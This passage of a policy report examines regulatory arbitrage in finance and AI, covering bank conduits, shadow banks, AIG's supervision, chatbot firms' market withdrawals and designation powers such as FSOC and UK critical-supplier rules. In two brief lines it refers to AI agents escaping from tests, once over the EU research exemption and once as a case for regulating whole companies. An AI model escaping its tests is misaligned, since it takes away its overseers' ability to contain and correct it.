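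This is good evidence that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements, but it does not show how many conduits would have existed without the capital saving. The published article calls arbitrage "an important motive", which is a safer conclusion than "the main motive", the wording in an earlier draft.

In August 2007 investors became worried about the assets and stopped renewing their paper. Even so, only 2.5% of the paper outstanding that July had defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues put at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Some banks were heavily exposed. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued paper worth slightly more than the bank's regulatory capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's conduits had issued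 paper worth more than twice its capital.

### Mortgages from lenders that are not banks

Banks owned the conduits, but business can also move outside banking regulation by going to a competitor. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied US mortgage lenders that do not take deposits and so fall outside much of that regulation. These "shadow banks" made about 30% of new home loans in 2007 and 50% in 2015. They made 75% of loans in the government insurance programme for borrowers with weaker credit.

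Two changes could explain why nonbank lenders gained mortgage business after the financial crisis. Regulators had imposed new burdens on banks, and online lenders such as Quicken Loans had made it much easier to apply for a mortgage. Comparing national figures from before and after the crisis would not separate their effects, so Buchak and colleagues compared counties. A national improvement in technology should reach every county, while the new burdens fell harder on some banks than on others.

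They used four increases in regulatory burden. Banks had to hold more capital, and new rules made it more expensive to own the right to collect mortgage payments on behalf of other lenders. Many banks also faced lawsuits over their past mortgage lending. The government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator of savings banks with a reputation for being lax, and gave its banks a new supervisor. In counties whose banks were more exposed to these changes, banks lost market share to shadow banks at about the time each change took effect.

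This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the more and less exposed counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. That assumption may not hold for lawsuits, because the banks that attracted the most of them may have been retreating for other reasons. According to slides on an earlier version of the study, shadow banks' share rose by 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to lawsuits than in one with none. Controlling for big banks' share of the county's market reduced the estimate by about two-thirds.

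To measure the effect of technology, the researchers compared online shadow banks with other shadow banks, which operate under the same rules. Online lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher and still grew quickly, which suggests that borrowers were willing to pay for convenience. The researchers then built a model in which banks and both kinds of shadow bank compete for borrowers. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth from 2008 to 2015, online technology for about 30%, and other causes for the rest.

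The county comparisons are stronger evidence than the 60% figure, which comes from a model that infers the regulatory burden from interest rates and market shares. The estimate could therefore include other disadvantages of banks. How much of this growth was arbitrage is also debatable, because banks did not disguise their loans and borrowers mostly chose lenders on price and convenience. The government still carried much of the risk, because shadow banks sold most of their loans with guarantees from the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In that respect the case resembles the conduits.

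Studies of other kinds of lending have similar findings. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes research by Tang on an accounting change that forced US banks to bring more than $600 billion of assets back onto their balance sheets in 2011 and hold capital against them. Affected banks made fewer personal loans, and in the counties where those banks were important, applications to LendingClub, a website that matches borrowers with investors, rose by 25%. The change ended one way of avoiding capital rules but sent some borrowers to a lending platform outside those rules. In large corporate loans, the share funded by shadow banks grew from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. Capital rules seem to have contributed, but the growth began long before the financial crisis, so post-crisis rules can't explain all of it.

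Another model, published in 2024 by Buchak, Seru and their co-authors in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, accounts for lending that moves between banks and shadow banks. In it, changes to capital requirements affect total lending much less than disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans. A regulator that watched only the banks might see their lending fall after a new capital rule and conclude that households were borrowing less, when many had gone to another lender. Similarly, a regulator that looked only at the chatbot companies that complied with its rules could miss users who had moved to one that did not.

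### Lending across borders

Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, add a second boundary, between countries with different rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, measured movement across it by combining data on lending by banks from 26 countries to borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007 with worldwide surveys of regulators about what their banks could and could not do. Banks from strict countries increased their lending more in countries with lighter rules and were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries there.

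A country might relax its rules because foreign money is already arriving, or tighten them because too much has arrived. Houston and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out. The pattern held when they controlled for countries' growth prospects and for permanent differences between countries, and when they tested whether changes in the rules went with changes in lending. That makes reverse causation less likely. But countries often change their banking rules along with other economic policies, and the effects are harder to separate with country-level data than with the county-level data Buchak and colleagues used.

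The totals are also a poor measure of risk. A French bank that lends more in a lightly regulated country may be evading French rules, or it may have found good customers there. Houston and colleagues found that lighter rules attracted much more money when the receiving country was rich and had strong property and creditor rights. Banks were looking for more than weak supervision, which makes a simple race to the bottom less likely.

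### AIG and its savings-bank supervisor

A company can also be inside the perimeter but have a supervisor badly suited to it. American International Group (AIG) was an insurance company with about $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. Its main supervisor at group level was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which specialised in savings banks, or thrifts. Buchak and colleagues later used the closure of the OTS in their study.

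AIG came under the OTS because it opened a savings bank. Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, testified in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the agency granted the charter in 1999 and the bank opened in 2000. Under US law, a company that owned a savings bank came under the OTS's supervision as a whole. AIG's savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. According to Finn, the law gave the OTS this authority mainly to stop the parent company from harming the savings bank, not to protect the parent or the economy.

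The danger was in another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps on securities based on mortgages. These contracts pay out if a loan or bond defaults. By the end of 2005 the subsidiary had $80 billion of these obligations. The contracts worked much like insurance, and an insurer would have had to set aside reserves for them. But Congress had deregulated such derivatives, and state insurance supervisors were barred from regulating AIG's sales of them.

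When the mortgage market fell, AIG's customers demanded cash as security, and AIG could not raise enough. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80%.

FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter of the report by the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes how little the OTS knew. John Reich, a former OTS director, compared the agency's supervision of AIG to "a gnat on an elephant". The OTS did a limited review about a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded cash from Financial Products, and concluded that the risk in the swaps was too small to measure. It began an in-depth review only ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for help.

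Finn's account is more favourable to the OTS. He says that in its 2005 examination the OTS found weaknesses in how Financial Products managed risk, that it urged AIG in early 2007 to revisit its financial models, and that it downgraded the company's rating in March 2008. AIG still did not raise enough money in time, and the OTS seems never to have understood the swaps well enough to insist that it do so.

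European law gave the OTS a larger role than it was prepared for. The EU required foreign financial groups operating there to have a group-wide supervisor equivalent to a European one. The OTS worked to persuade the EU that it could fill this role for AIG, and learned in January 2007 that it had succeeded. Finn stresses that this gave the agency no new legal powers. But European regulators could reasonably believe that someone was watching the whole company. The US Government Accountability Office had found that the OTS lacked the expertise it needed, according to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job*.

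The commission concluded that AIG had engaged in regulatory arbitrage, partly by "selecting a weak federal regulator". Finn points out that Financial Products had been operating long before the OTS became AIG's supervisor, so AIG can't have chosen the OTS in order to start that business. But Financial Products wrote most of the swaps between 2003 and 2005, after the OTS had taken over. The dates are consistent with the commission's view, but they don't show why AIG opened the savings bank. An insurer might open one simply to sell mortgages and savings accounts to its insurance customers.

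A better supervisor might not have prevented all the damage either. AIG's insurance companies also lent out securities for cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities that lost value. This programme held $90 billion at its peak and put great strain on AIG's cash supply. The insurance companies were regulated, and Finn says their regulators had approved the agreements under which AIG ran the programme.

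The rescue ended AIG's legal status as a savings-bank owner, which removed it from the OTS's jurisdiction. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), part of a quarterly report to Congress, notes that AIG's financial business outside insurance then had no consolidated banking regulator for more than two years. The gap lasted until federal officials designated the company for supervision in 2013.

AI groups could end up in a similar position, because regulators often supervise them through one product. Ofcom supervises X, for example, but its powers over the rest of xAI are much narrower. Such a regulator may know a lot about the product and very little about the part of the company where the risk is growing. Outsiders may also assume that it is responsible for both, as European regulators could with the OTS.

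### Documented responses by AI companies

The clearest cases among AI companies are withdrawals. The companion chatbot service Chub AI, for example, blocked Australian users after the eSafety Commissioner questioned it about child safety. Character.AI received a similar demand but stayed and changed its product. Complying was therefore possible, though Chub AI may not have been willing to do what it required.

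In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming Llama models that could handle images in the EU, because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". Llama models have downloadable weights, so Meta enforced this through the licence. The Llama 3.2 licence withheld the image models from people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta's complaint was reportedly about using Europeans' data for training, yet it planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is very similar. Uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law may have mattered more than the law's content.

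A withdrawal can also be a temporary response to enforcement. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and age checks to comply.

None of these cases is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, which requires the risk to stay much the same. The bank conduits, by contrast, let banks keep both the profit and the risk. When Chub AI left Australia, it gave up its Australian customers, and the risk it posed to them presumably fell. Whether Australia's overall risk fell depends on what those customers did next. If they moved to a companion app that ignored eSafety altogether, the rule may have made them less safe.

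Online safety laws give companies less reason to relocate than banking laws do. The Australian and Californian laws apply according to where users are, so moving the head office to a lenient country would not exempt a company that kept serving users there, although it might make fines harder to collect. The company would still have to comply, leave the market or change its product so that the law no longer applies. Rules on training and internal use are different, because a developer could do that work in another country and still sell the finished model worldwide.

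### Plausible and speculative forms of avoidance

Companies could plausibly change their products to escape a legal definition, because doing so would often cost little. In the United Kingdom, a companion app can stay outside the Online Safety Act by offering no web search, no sharing between users and no pornography. But a small company might leave out search and sharing simply because they cost money to build, so a product that falls outside a definition is not by itself evidence that its maker was trying to avoid the law.

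ChatGPT is a counterexample. OpenAI offered web search even though the feature could bring ChatGPT into the top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act, which it eventually did. Search was evidently worth more to OpenAI than avoiding that tier. A smaller company with less to gain from search could reasonably decide not to offer it.

Companies may also avoid regulation through how they count their users. A chatbot company near the EU's threshold of 45 million users might stay below it by counting only people who use its search feature, as OpenAI does, though that method also has a reasonable legal basis. Similarly, SB 243 as first passed gave companion chatbot companies a reason not to find out which of their users were children.

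Separating the developer from the company that deals with the public can have the same effect as arbitrage, even if nobody intends it, because most of the duties then fall on the company with less control over the model. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to sell access to their models, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence of avoidance. Stronger evidence would be a developer moving its consumer chatbot into a separate company while keeping control of it. xAI did nearly the reverse when it bought X, which combined a developer with a platform that deals with the public.

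The claim that companies train models to stay below a computing threshold is more speculative. Outsiders believe that few models exceed SB 53's threshold, which could reflect avoidance, but could also mean that companies had too few chips or found that another method gave better results for the money. OpenAI released the small but capable o1-mini a year before SB 53 became law. Since developers rarely publish their computing totals, outsiders can't tell whether a model stopped just below the threshold or well below it.

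Moving training abroad, splitting a training run between companies, and describing a product as research to use an exemption are also speculative tactics. They are possible under some of the laws, although legislators have anticipated related tactics. SB 53, for example, counts affiliates' revenue. The dispute over whether the EU's research exemption covers agents that escaped from tests is about the exemption's scope, and does not suggest that the companies set up the tests to use it.

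### How researchers could measure avoidance

These cases do not show how much AI business moves because of regulation. Measuring that would require comparisons like those in the banking studies. One approach would be to look for models clustering just below a law's computing threshold. If companies adjust their training to avoid the law, the clustering should appear only after it passes. Researchers would need the computing total of every large model, including those below the threshold, which a regulator would miss if it collected figures only from companies above it. There may also be too few frontier models for a clear pattern to appear.

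User thresholds would be easier to study. Researchers could search the user numbers that platforms and search engines must publish in the EU for services that stay just below the 45 million threshold or change how they count users as they approach it. But a chatbot company that believes its product is neither a platform nor a search engine may publish no figure.

Researchers could also copy the county comparisons by recording when each company launched each feature in each country and checking whether launches slowed where the rules had become stricter. Australia's codes on companion chatbots came fully into force in March 2026, so a study might compare launches there with those in New Zealand before and after that date. It would have to allow for companies that changed their plans when the government announced the codes. To find out whether the risk had moved, it would also need data on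 where users went, such as app downloads and web traffic, including traffic through services that hide a user's location.

Motive is harder to establish. Acharya and colleagues inferred it by comparing guarantees that reduced the capital banks had to hold with guarantees that did not. For chatbots, researchers could compare features that bring a product under a law, such as sharing between users, with features of similar cost that have no legal effect. If companies removed mainly the features that brought them under the law after it passed, avoidance would be a likely reason. Internal emails obtained in an investigation would be more direct evidence, although companies often have several reasons for one decision.

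### Whether some arbitrage is healthy

Not all economists think governments should try to stop regulatory arbitrage. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Taboada (2015) summarises his research with Andrew Karolyi on banks that bought banks in other countries. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the target banks' countries had, and share prices reacted better to such deals. Karolyi concluded that some forms of arbitrage may be no cause for concern. For example, a bank from a strict country might bring better risk management to the one it buys.

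Houston and colleagues also acknowledge that competition between countries' rules can help banks escape costly regulation and make markets more efficient. For AI, the benefit might be that legislators learn about the drawbacks of their rules when they see that a useful model is unavailable in their country, and can compare results with a neighbour that chose differently. If every country adopted the same rules at once, mistakes in those rules would be much harder to discover.

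Share prices, however, measure shareholders' gains and leave out possible losses to everyone else. Conduits were profitable until August 2007, so bank shareholders had little reason to object to them before then. When AIG's bet went wrong, taxpayers had to lend it money. Competition between rules works best when the people who choose a lenient rule also bear its consequences.

That condition holds better for some AI products than for others. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large London office development, because British banks were not exposed to the loans. Australia can take a similar view of Chub AI, as long as the block works and its former users do not move to something worse. It would have more reason to worry about a developer that moved abroad and published an image model there, because anyone could download the model and use it to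 make sexual images of Australian children.

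## Powers to designate firms outside the line: FSOC, the CFPB and critical suppliers

Moving the regulatory perimeter can take years, as it did for buy now, pay later lending in Britain. A designation power should be quicker, because it needs no new statute. In 2010 the United States created two such powers, one for firms that could endanger the financial system and one for firms that put their customers at risk. The United Kingdom and the European Union later gave financial authorities power over technology companies that banks depend on.

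### When a rule needs to cover the whole firm

Borio and colleagues offer a test for when a rule about one activity is enough and when regulators need to look at the whole firm. They call a rule entity-based if it depends on more than one part of a firm's balance sheet, and so limits how the firm combines its activities. For example, banks must hold extra capital when lending across the economy grows too fast. That rule responds to a single activity, but it is entity-based because the amount of extra capital also depends on each bank's own mix of loans and funding.

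Whether a rule should cover an activity or a whole firm depends on where the trouble would start. A software fault could stop card payments across a country while every payment company stayed solvent, so a technical standard for payments is the better remedy there. A bank, by contrast, lends for 25 years with money that depositors can withdraw tomorrow, and if it fails, its lending and its payments stop together. The danger comes from combining loans and deposits, so a rule about either one alone would not address it. Borio and colleagues therefore think most regulation for financial stability has to be entity-based.

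The two types can also reinforce each other. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value reduces what a bank loses on each bad loan, and a capital requirement helps the bank survive the remaining losses.

Regulators and banks often call for "same activity, same risk, same regulation" so that competitors face equal terms, but Borio and colleagues conclude that even activity-based rules need not create a level playing field. Suppose one company handles 60% of a country's card payments and another handles 2%. If regulators want each company to be equally unlikely to fail, the same standard suits both. If they want to protect the payment system, the larger company needs a stricter standard, because its failure would leave most shops unable to take cards. That standard is still activity-based, since it concerns only payments, but it puts the larger company at a disadvantage.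 Borio and colleagues suggest that the slogan would mean more if its users specified whose failure worries them and which type of rule should be the same.

Large technology companies that offer payments and loans test this argument. In *Big tech regulation*, Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans, Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements and colleagues (2022) accept that activity-based rules are essential but think they leave too much out. Many technology groups already comply with such rules through subsidiaries that hold financial licences, but the greatest risks come from the rest of the group. A company can use data from its online shop to decide whom to lend to and quickly dominate a lending market, while also selling cloud services to the banks it competes with. A regulator that supervised only the lending subsidiary would see little of this.

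Ehrentraud and colleagues consider two remedies. Under "segregation", the group would have to separate its financial services from its other business and follow rules on sharing data and technology between them. Under "inclusion", legislators would create a new regulatory category for the whole group, including the parent company. Its rules would mostly cover governance, treatment of customers and keeping services running, with capital requirements only where appropriate. Ehrentraud and colleagues describe segregation as arguably simpler and bolder, and inclusion as better tailored to how these companies work. Borio and colleagues point out that the firewalls segregation requires could undermine the business model by cutting off the data that makes the services attractive.

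The test transfers only partly to AI. Borio and colleagues define failure as insolvency or a disruption to a firm's functioning, but an AI developer can do harm while it is profitable and all its systems are working, for example if thieves copy a model's weights. Regulators can still ask whether a danger comes from one product or from the way a company combines its operations. A companion app's messages to a teenager are one activity, while an agent that escapes from a test raises questions about the company's security, training methods and staff decisions. The escape example supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company.

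### FSOC's power over non-bank financial firms

In response to failures such as the supervision of AIG, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and most of its other voting members head federal financial regulators. According to the notice of its guidance in the Federal Register (2023), the council can place a non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's material financial distress or its activities could threaten US financial stability.

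FSOC can use this power only on companies that are predominantly financial, which the Act defines as having at least 85% of their revenue or assets related to financial activities. It therefore could not designate OpenAI, however much banks came to rely on its models.

The Act requires two-thirds of the council's ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, to support a proposed designation. The company can contest the proposal at a private hearing before the final vote, which requires the same majority. The company then has 30 days to sue, and the council must review each designation at least once a year.

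FSOC has used the power four times. It designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential Financial that September and MetLife, the largest US life insurer, in December 2014. After its designation, GE Capital sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, and FSOC released it in June 2016. That is the best evidence that designation can make a firm safer, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave banking.

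The insurers' experience was less encouraging. The Federal Reserve knew how to set capital requirements for banks, but an insurer's main obligations are policies that may not pay out for decades. The Federal Reserve did not propose an approach for the designated insurers until June 2016, nearly three years after AIG's designation, and FSOC released the last of them from designation before the rules were finished.

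### The MetLife ruling

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. FSOC's 2012 guidance had listed factors, such as how much a company has borrowed, for judging the company's vulnerability to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed that the company was already in distress and asked only how far the damage would spread. Collyer held that this was a change of policy that FSOC had not acknowledged. She also found that FSOC had not properly estimated the losses that MetLife's failure would cause.

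FSOC's position was reasonable as policy, whatever its procedural faults. The chance that a large company will collapse is hard to estimate until the collapse is close. If a council had needed to show in 2006 that AIG was likely to fail, it probably could not have, because the company and its supervisor still thought its swaps carried very little risk.

Collyer also ruled that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. Cost is not among the factors the Act lists for the council to weigh, but the list ends with any other "risk-related" factors the council thinks appropriate. Collyer reasoned that heavy costs could make a company more vulnerable. This reasoning seems too broad, since almost any cost affects a company's finances, though it is fair to ask whether a regulator's remedy will do more good than harm.

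The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration and MetLife agreed to end the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on these questions. FSOC rescinded the designations of AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has not designated a company since MetLife, more than a decade ago.

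### Changes to FSOC's guidance

FSOC has changed its approach to designation several times since 2012, though its statutory power has stayed the same. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it adopted guidance that put activities first and required it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before designating a firm. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance removed those requirements. On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose largely restoring the 2019 version, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

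Under the proposal, FSOC would first look for risks in particular activities across the market and would designate a firm only for risks that this approach did not adequately address, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FSOC issues updated guidance on nonbank financial company designations* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), describes a longer and narrower path to designation. Comments closed on 14 May. In July, the council of inspectors general (CIGFO) still described the revisions as "proposed" in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

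Regulators have good reason to start with activities. If several insurers sell the same risky product, designating only the largest burdens one competitor and leaves the risk at the others. But the label "activity-based" can mislead. Borio and colleagues note that international standard-setters apply it to their approach to investment funds, although the main tools are limits on each fund's borrowing and on how much of its money it puts into assets that are slow to sell. Those limits apply to the fund as a whole, so they are entity-based.

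FSOC also has no power to write rules for activities. It can recommend that the regulator responsible for an activity adopt stricter standards, and the regulator must either do so or explain why not. If no regulator is responsible, the council can address the activity only by recommending that Congress pass a law. The activity-based approach is therefore weakest where a company falls outside every other regulator's perimeter, which is where a designation power is most useful.

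### The CFPB and Google's payment arm

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) got its power from the same Act and needs much less evidence to use it. It may supervise a non-bank firm if it has "reasonable cause to determine" that the firm's conduct "poses risks to consumers" of financial products. It must first notify the firm and give it a reasonable opportunity to respond. The firm can also consent to supervision. Once a firm is under supervision, the bureau's staff can examine the entire firm for compliance, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB proposes to narrow risk based supervision* explains.

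The CFPB wrote procedures in 2013 for designating nonbank firms for supervision based on risk, but made no publicly known use of them for nine years. In 2022 it announced that it would start using this "dormant authority", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB updates risk based nonbank supervision designation process* (2024). The CFPB said the power would help it "keep pace with fast-moving consumer finance markets". It had kept everything about these proceedings confidential until new rules in 2022 allowed its director to publish the final decisions. In April 2024 it simplified the procedure, partly to encourage firms to volunteer for supervision.

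By September 2025 the bureau had conducted fewer than 20 such proceedings, although the power potentially covered more than 150,000 firms, according to CU Times' *CFPB reverses course on supervisory disclosure rule* (2025). Most of these proceedings used the confidential, consensual route. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says only a few contested designations are publicly known, and it names World Acceptance Corporation, a consumer lender, in 2023 and Google Payment Corporation in 2024.

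The Google case concerned a service for sending money to friends. The bureau relied on customer complaints about fraud and how Google had handled disputed transfers. Google had already closed the service in the United States, but the statute also covers a firm that "has engaged" in risky conduct. Google sued at once, arguing that a small number of complaints about a discontinued product could not justify supervising the company. The bureau, by then under the second Trump administration, withdrew the designation in 2025, and the lawsuit ended without a ruling.

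Google had a point that examining a service that no longer exists protects nobody. The bureau would answer that the same company still ran other payment services, and that its past handling of complaints was evidence of how it might handle new ones. This is a familiar argument for supervising a company as a whole, but the case was an awkward first test of the power against a large technology company.

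In September 2025 the bureau made these proceedings confidential again. According to Mondaq's *CFPB looks to amend supervisory designation proceedings*, it argued that publishing contested designations had pressured firms to consent to supervision to protect their reputations. The concern is reasonable, because the bureau acts on limited evidence and does not have to show that a firm broke the law. But when the proceedings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the bureau uses its power fairly, or at all.

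The bureau also proposed to define risky conduct as conduct with a high likelihood of causing significant harm. It had declined to define the term in 2013. The definition would give firms more certainty, but it could require the bureau to find strong evidence of harm before it had access to a firm's records, and regulators often obtain that evidence through supervision.

Politicians also closed off supervision by rule. In November 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule to supervise all large payment apps as a class, which would have included Google's. Congress overturned it in May 2025 under a law that bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The CFPB still has the statutory power to designate individual firms, and a future director could use it again.

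### Critical suppliers to British finance

Banks increasingly run their systems on other companies' computers. If a large cloud provider failed, many banks, even well-managed ones, could lose their services at once. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the UK Treasury designate such a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier does not need to be a financial firm.

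The Treasury designates each supplier by regulations, usually on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA, but it can act without one. The statutory criteria include the number and type of financial firms that use the supplier (HM Treasury, 2024). The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

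The regulators can then demand information, test the supplier's ability to recover from disruption, and make and enforce rules. Their authority covers only the systemic services that the supplier provides to the financial sector. The banks remain responsible for the risks of using the supplier.

The regulators published their rules for suppliers in November 2024, but the Treasury designated none until July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four as British or European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and the payment and technology companies Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock is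 best known as an asset manager, but it also provides banks and investors with software called Aladdin.

In statements released with the announcements, all nine companies supported the regime or promised to cooperate. Google's cloud business welcomed oversight in Britain less than two years after Google's payment arm had sued to avoid it in the United States. Under the British regime, regulators ask suppliers to keep their services running, which their customers already want, and the authorities do not present designation as criticism. The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, told Parliament that designation implied no judgement on a supplier's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

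That statement also guards against the halo effect that helped London Capital & Finance sell its bonds. Without it, a cloud company could advertise its designation as if the Bank of England had approved its products.

### Whether AI model providers are covered

Britain has not yet designated any company whose main business is training AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The committee also wrote to six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their role in supplying AI to finance, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance*.

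The Bank of England confirmed that an AI provider "could be designated as a CTP" (critical third party) if a failure of its services would endanger financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In the same letter, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

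Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Lucy Rigby, the minister at the time, would not say which companies the Treasury was considering, to protect the integrity of the process. The Treasury made its first designations three months later. The committee's pressure may have helped, but the Bank had already reported in December 2025 that officials were gathering evidence.

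The Treasury may have had good reasons to start with cloud companies. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted the most advanced AI in ways that would create systemic risk, though she expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. The evidence of dependence has become stronger since then. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record participants at a June meeting saying that a few companies supply most models and computing power, with limited alternatives. This is weak evidence because it came from a survey within the participants' own professional network. A survey by the Bank and the FCA provides stronger evidence. It found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

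The existing designations may already cover some of these models. Google sells access to its own Gemini models through its cloud business, and Microsoft and Amazon sell models from other developers. If regulators decided that such a service was systemic, they could examine how it would recover from an outage. But they would be dealing with the subsidiary that sells the service, and their powers would not extend to how the developer trained the model. A bank that bought access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic would be using a supplier outside the regime.

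Even designating OpenAI would address only a narrow risk. The regime is designed for cases such as when a bank's rented fraud-detection model stops working, particularly if twenty other banks rent the same model. If a rented model gives the bank's customers poor advice, the bank is responsible. If criminals use the model to find weaknesses in the bank's software, the supplier's service is working normally and the regime does little to restrain such use.

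The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, is worried about that last case. In July it judged that advances in frontier AI had significantly increased the risk from cyberattacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). It called for effective use of the critical third-party regime as one response. That could make banks' suppliers harder to attack, but it would not give financial regulators a say in whether a developer releases a model that is good at attacking those suppliers.

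The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The European Union's list

The EU moved faster to designate critical suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply in January 2025, and that November the EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities published a first list of 19 critical technology suppliers. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and SAP, but no company whose main business was training AI models.

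European authorities choose which suppliers to designate partly from records that financial firms must keep of their technology contracts. They consider how many important institutions rely on a supplier for critical functions and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A supplier has six weeks to object after being notified, and one that is not chosen can ask to be designated. The records are an advantage because the authorities can notice growing dependence on a model developer without first having power over it.

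One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can inspect the supplier, make recommendations, and impose daily penalties for withholding information, but it can't force the supplier to follow its recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service, but that threat may not be credible against a cloud company whose sudden loss would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

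### Why designation powers go unused

Political opposition explains only part of FSOC's inactivity. The Biden administration made designation easier in 2023 but still designated no firms. Designation can be quicker than passing a new statute, but the time it takes may also have been a factor. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of the review, and designated it 17 months later. If the council had started a review of the same length when it adopted its new guidance in November 2023, it would have finished around April 2025, three months after the administration left office.

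Regulators are also more likely to be sued for designating a company than for leaving it out. A designated company can challenge the decision, and its lawyers can search years of guidance for inconsistencies, as MetLife's did, while people who might suffer if a dangerous firm stays outside the perimeter usually have no decision to challenge. This gives regulators a reason to put off difficult cases. Parliamentary pressure like Hillier's can offset this a little, but the Treasury's secrecy about candidates made it hard for her committee to know whether officials had rejected a company or not yet considered it.

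A numerical threshold gives companies less to dispute. Amazon and Zalando both lost their challenges to designation under the EU's Digital Services Act, which relies on a count of users. FSOC's judgement about what might happen if MetLife failed was much easier to attack. But a threshold covers only what legislators knew how to measure, and a dangerous AI developer might have few users and modest revenue. A law can add a discretionary power for such cases, as Canada's Bill C-34 would for smaller chatbots, but companies would probably aim most of their lawsuits at it.

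Companies also resist designation less when it requires less of them. MetLife faced new capital requirements and group-wide supervision, while Britain's critical suppliers face rules about keeping certain services running. An AI law that required only information and incident reports could probably win developers' cooperation. Developers would be less likely to cooperate if regulators could delay a model's release, because they would have strong commercial reasons to fight that power in court.

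It also matters whether regulators write the rules before they designate a firm. The Federal Reserve supervised AIG for four years without finishing the capital rules that were supposed to make supervision worthwhile. British regulators wrote their rules for suppliers 20 months before the first designation, so the companies knew what it would involve. That order would be hard to follow for AI developers, because regulators would have to write rules about training and internal use before they had the power to see how any developer handles them.

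## Proposals for a backstop supervisor of AI developers

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has to select companies for supervision one by one, and it has not selected any since 2014. Most proposals for a backstop supervisor of AI developers would instead cover companies automatically, usually because they train very large models. Most of these proposals come from the United States, and none is yet law.

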